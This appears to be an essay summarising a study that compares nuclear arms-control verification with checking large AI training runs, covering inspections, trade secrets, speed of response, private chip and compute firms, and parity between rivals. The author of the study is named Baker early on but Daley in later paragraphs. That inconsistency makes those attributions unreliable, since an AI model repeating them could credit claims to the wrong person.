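Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, compares three groups of nuclear agreements: those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. He is cautiously optimistic, concluding that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking large AI training runs would be no worse than problems that nuclear negotiators solved.

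Success in these cases is hard to interpret because so few countries tried to evade the strongest verification systems. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than a verified treaty allowed. Good monitoring may have deterred them, or they may have seen little use for the extra weapons. Baker takes the lack of known attempts as some evidence that the countries thought the systems were reliable.

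To prepare, he recommends that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and that governments start with a limited system they can strengthen later. Nuclear inspectors found simple ways to protect secrets. Under New START, for instance, the inspected side opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

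Starting small also has good precedents. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, then other declared facilities, and eventually looked for undeclared ones. But governments strengthened the system most after Iraq nearly built a bomb. The IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, while others needed each country's approval and took years longer. An AI agreement would need to lower its limits on training compute as algorithms improved, and it might not keep up if every member had to ratify each change.

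The biggest practical difference between past arms control and AI is speed. The Group of Scientific Experts had two decades for its tests, and Washington ended the INF Treaty about five years after accusing Russia of violating it. In Li Gan's main example of an AI pause, a response has to come within 12 months. Daley therefore wants rivals to test monitoring tools in short, revisable cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. Another difference is that nuclear negotiators had seen what their weapons could do, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

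Private ownership makes AI inspections harder to arrange. Governments controlled the missiles and bases they opened to each other, but an AI agreement would rely heavily on companies that develop models, rent out computing power and make chips, each with its own secrets to protect. Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to have their own commercial plants inspected. In 1998 the IAEA reported that it knew of no substantiated leak of the confidential information it had collected since 1970. The United States and China could likewise agree to inspections that cover their leading companies equally, although a stolen training method might be worth much more to a competitor than the layout of a power plant.

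Nuclear material and AI chips both have civilian uses, but enriching uranium for a bomb scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect. A forbidden training run leaves no comparable trace outside the data centre, and the same chips may have been serving ordinary customers an hour earlier. Inspectors might have to judge what happened from software, models and records, which nuclear inspectors have not had to do. The AI supply chain should be easier to monitor, since far fewer places can make advanced chips than can produce or process uranium.

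The rivals also have no settled parity in AI. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. According to *The IAEA Solution*, this made restraint easier because once a country could largely destroy its enemy even after being attacked, more warheads added little to its security. Further progress in AI may continue to bring large advantages, and a country that expects to dominate its rivals has less reason to accept parity.
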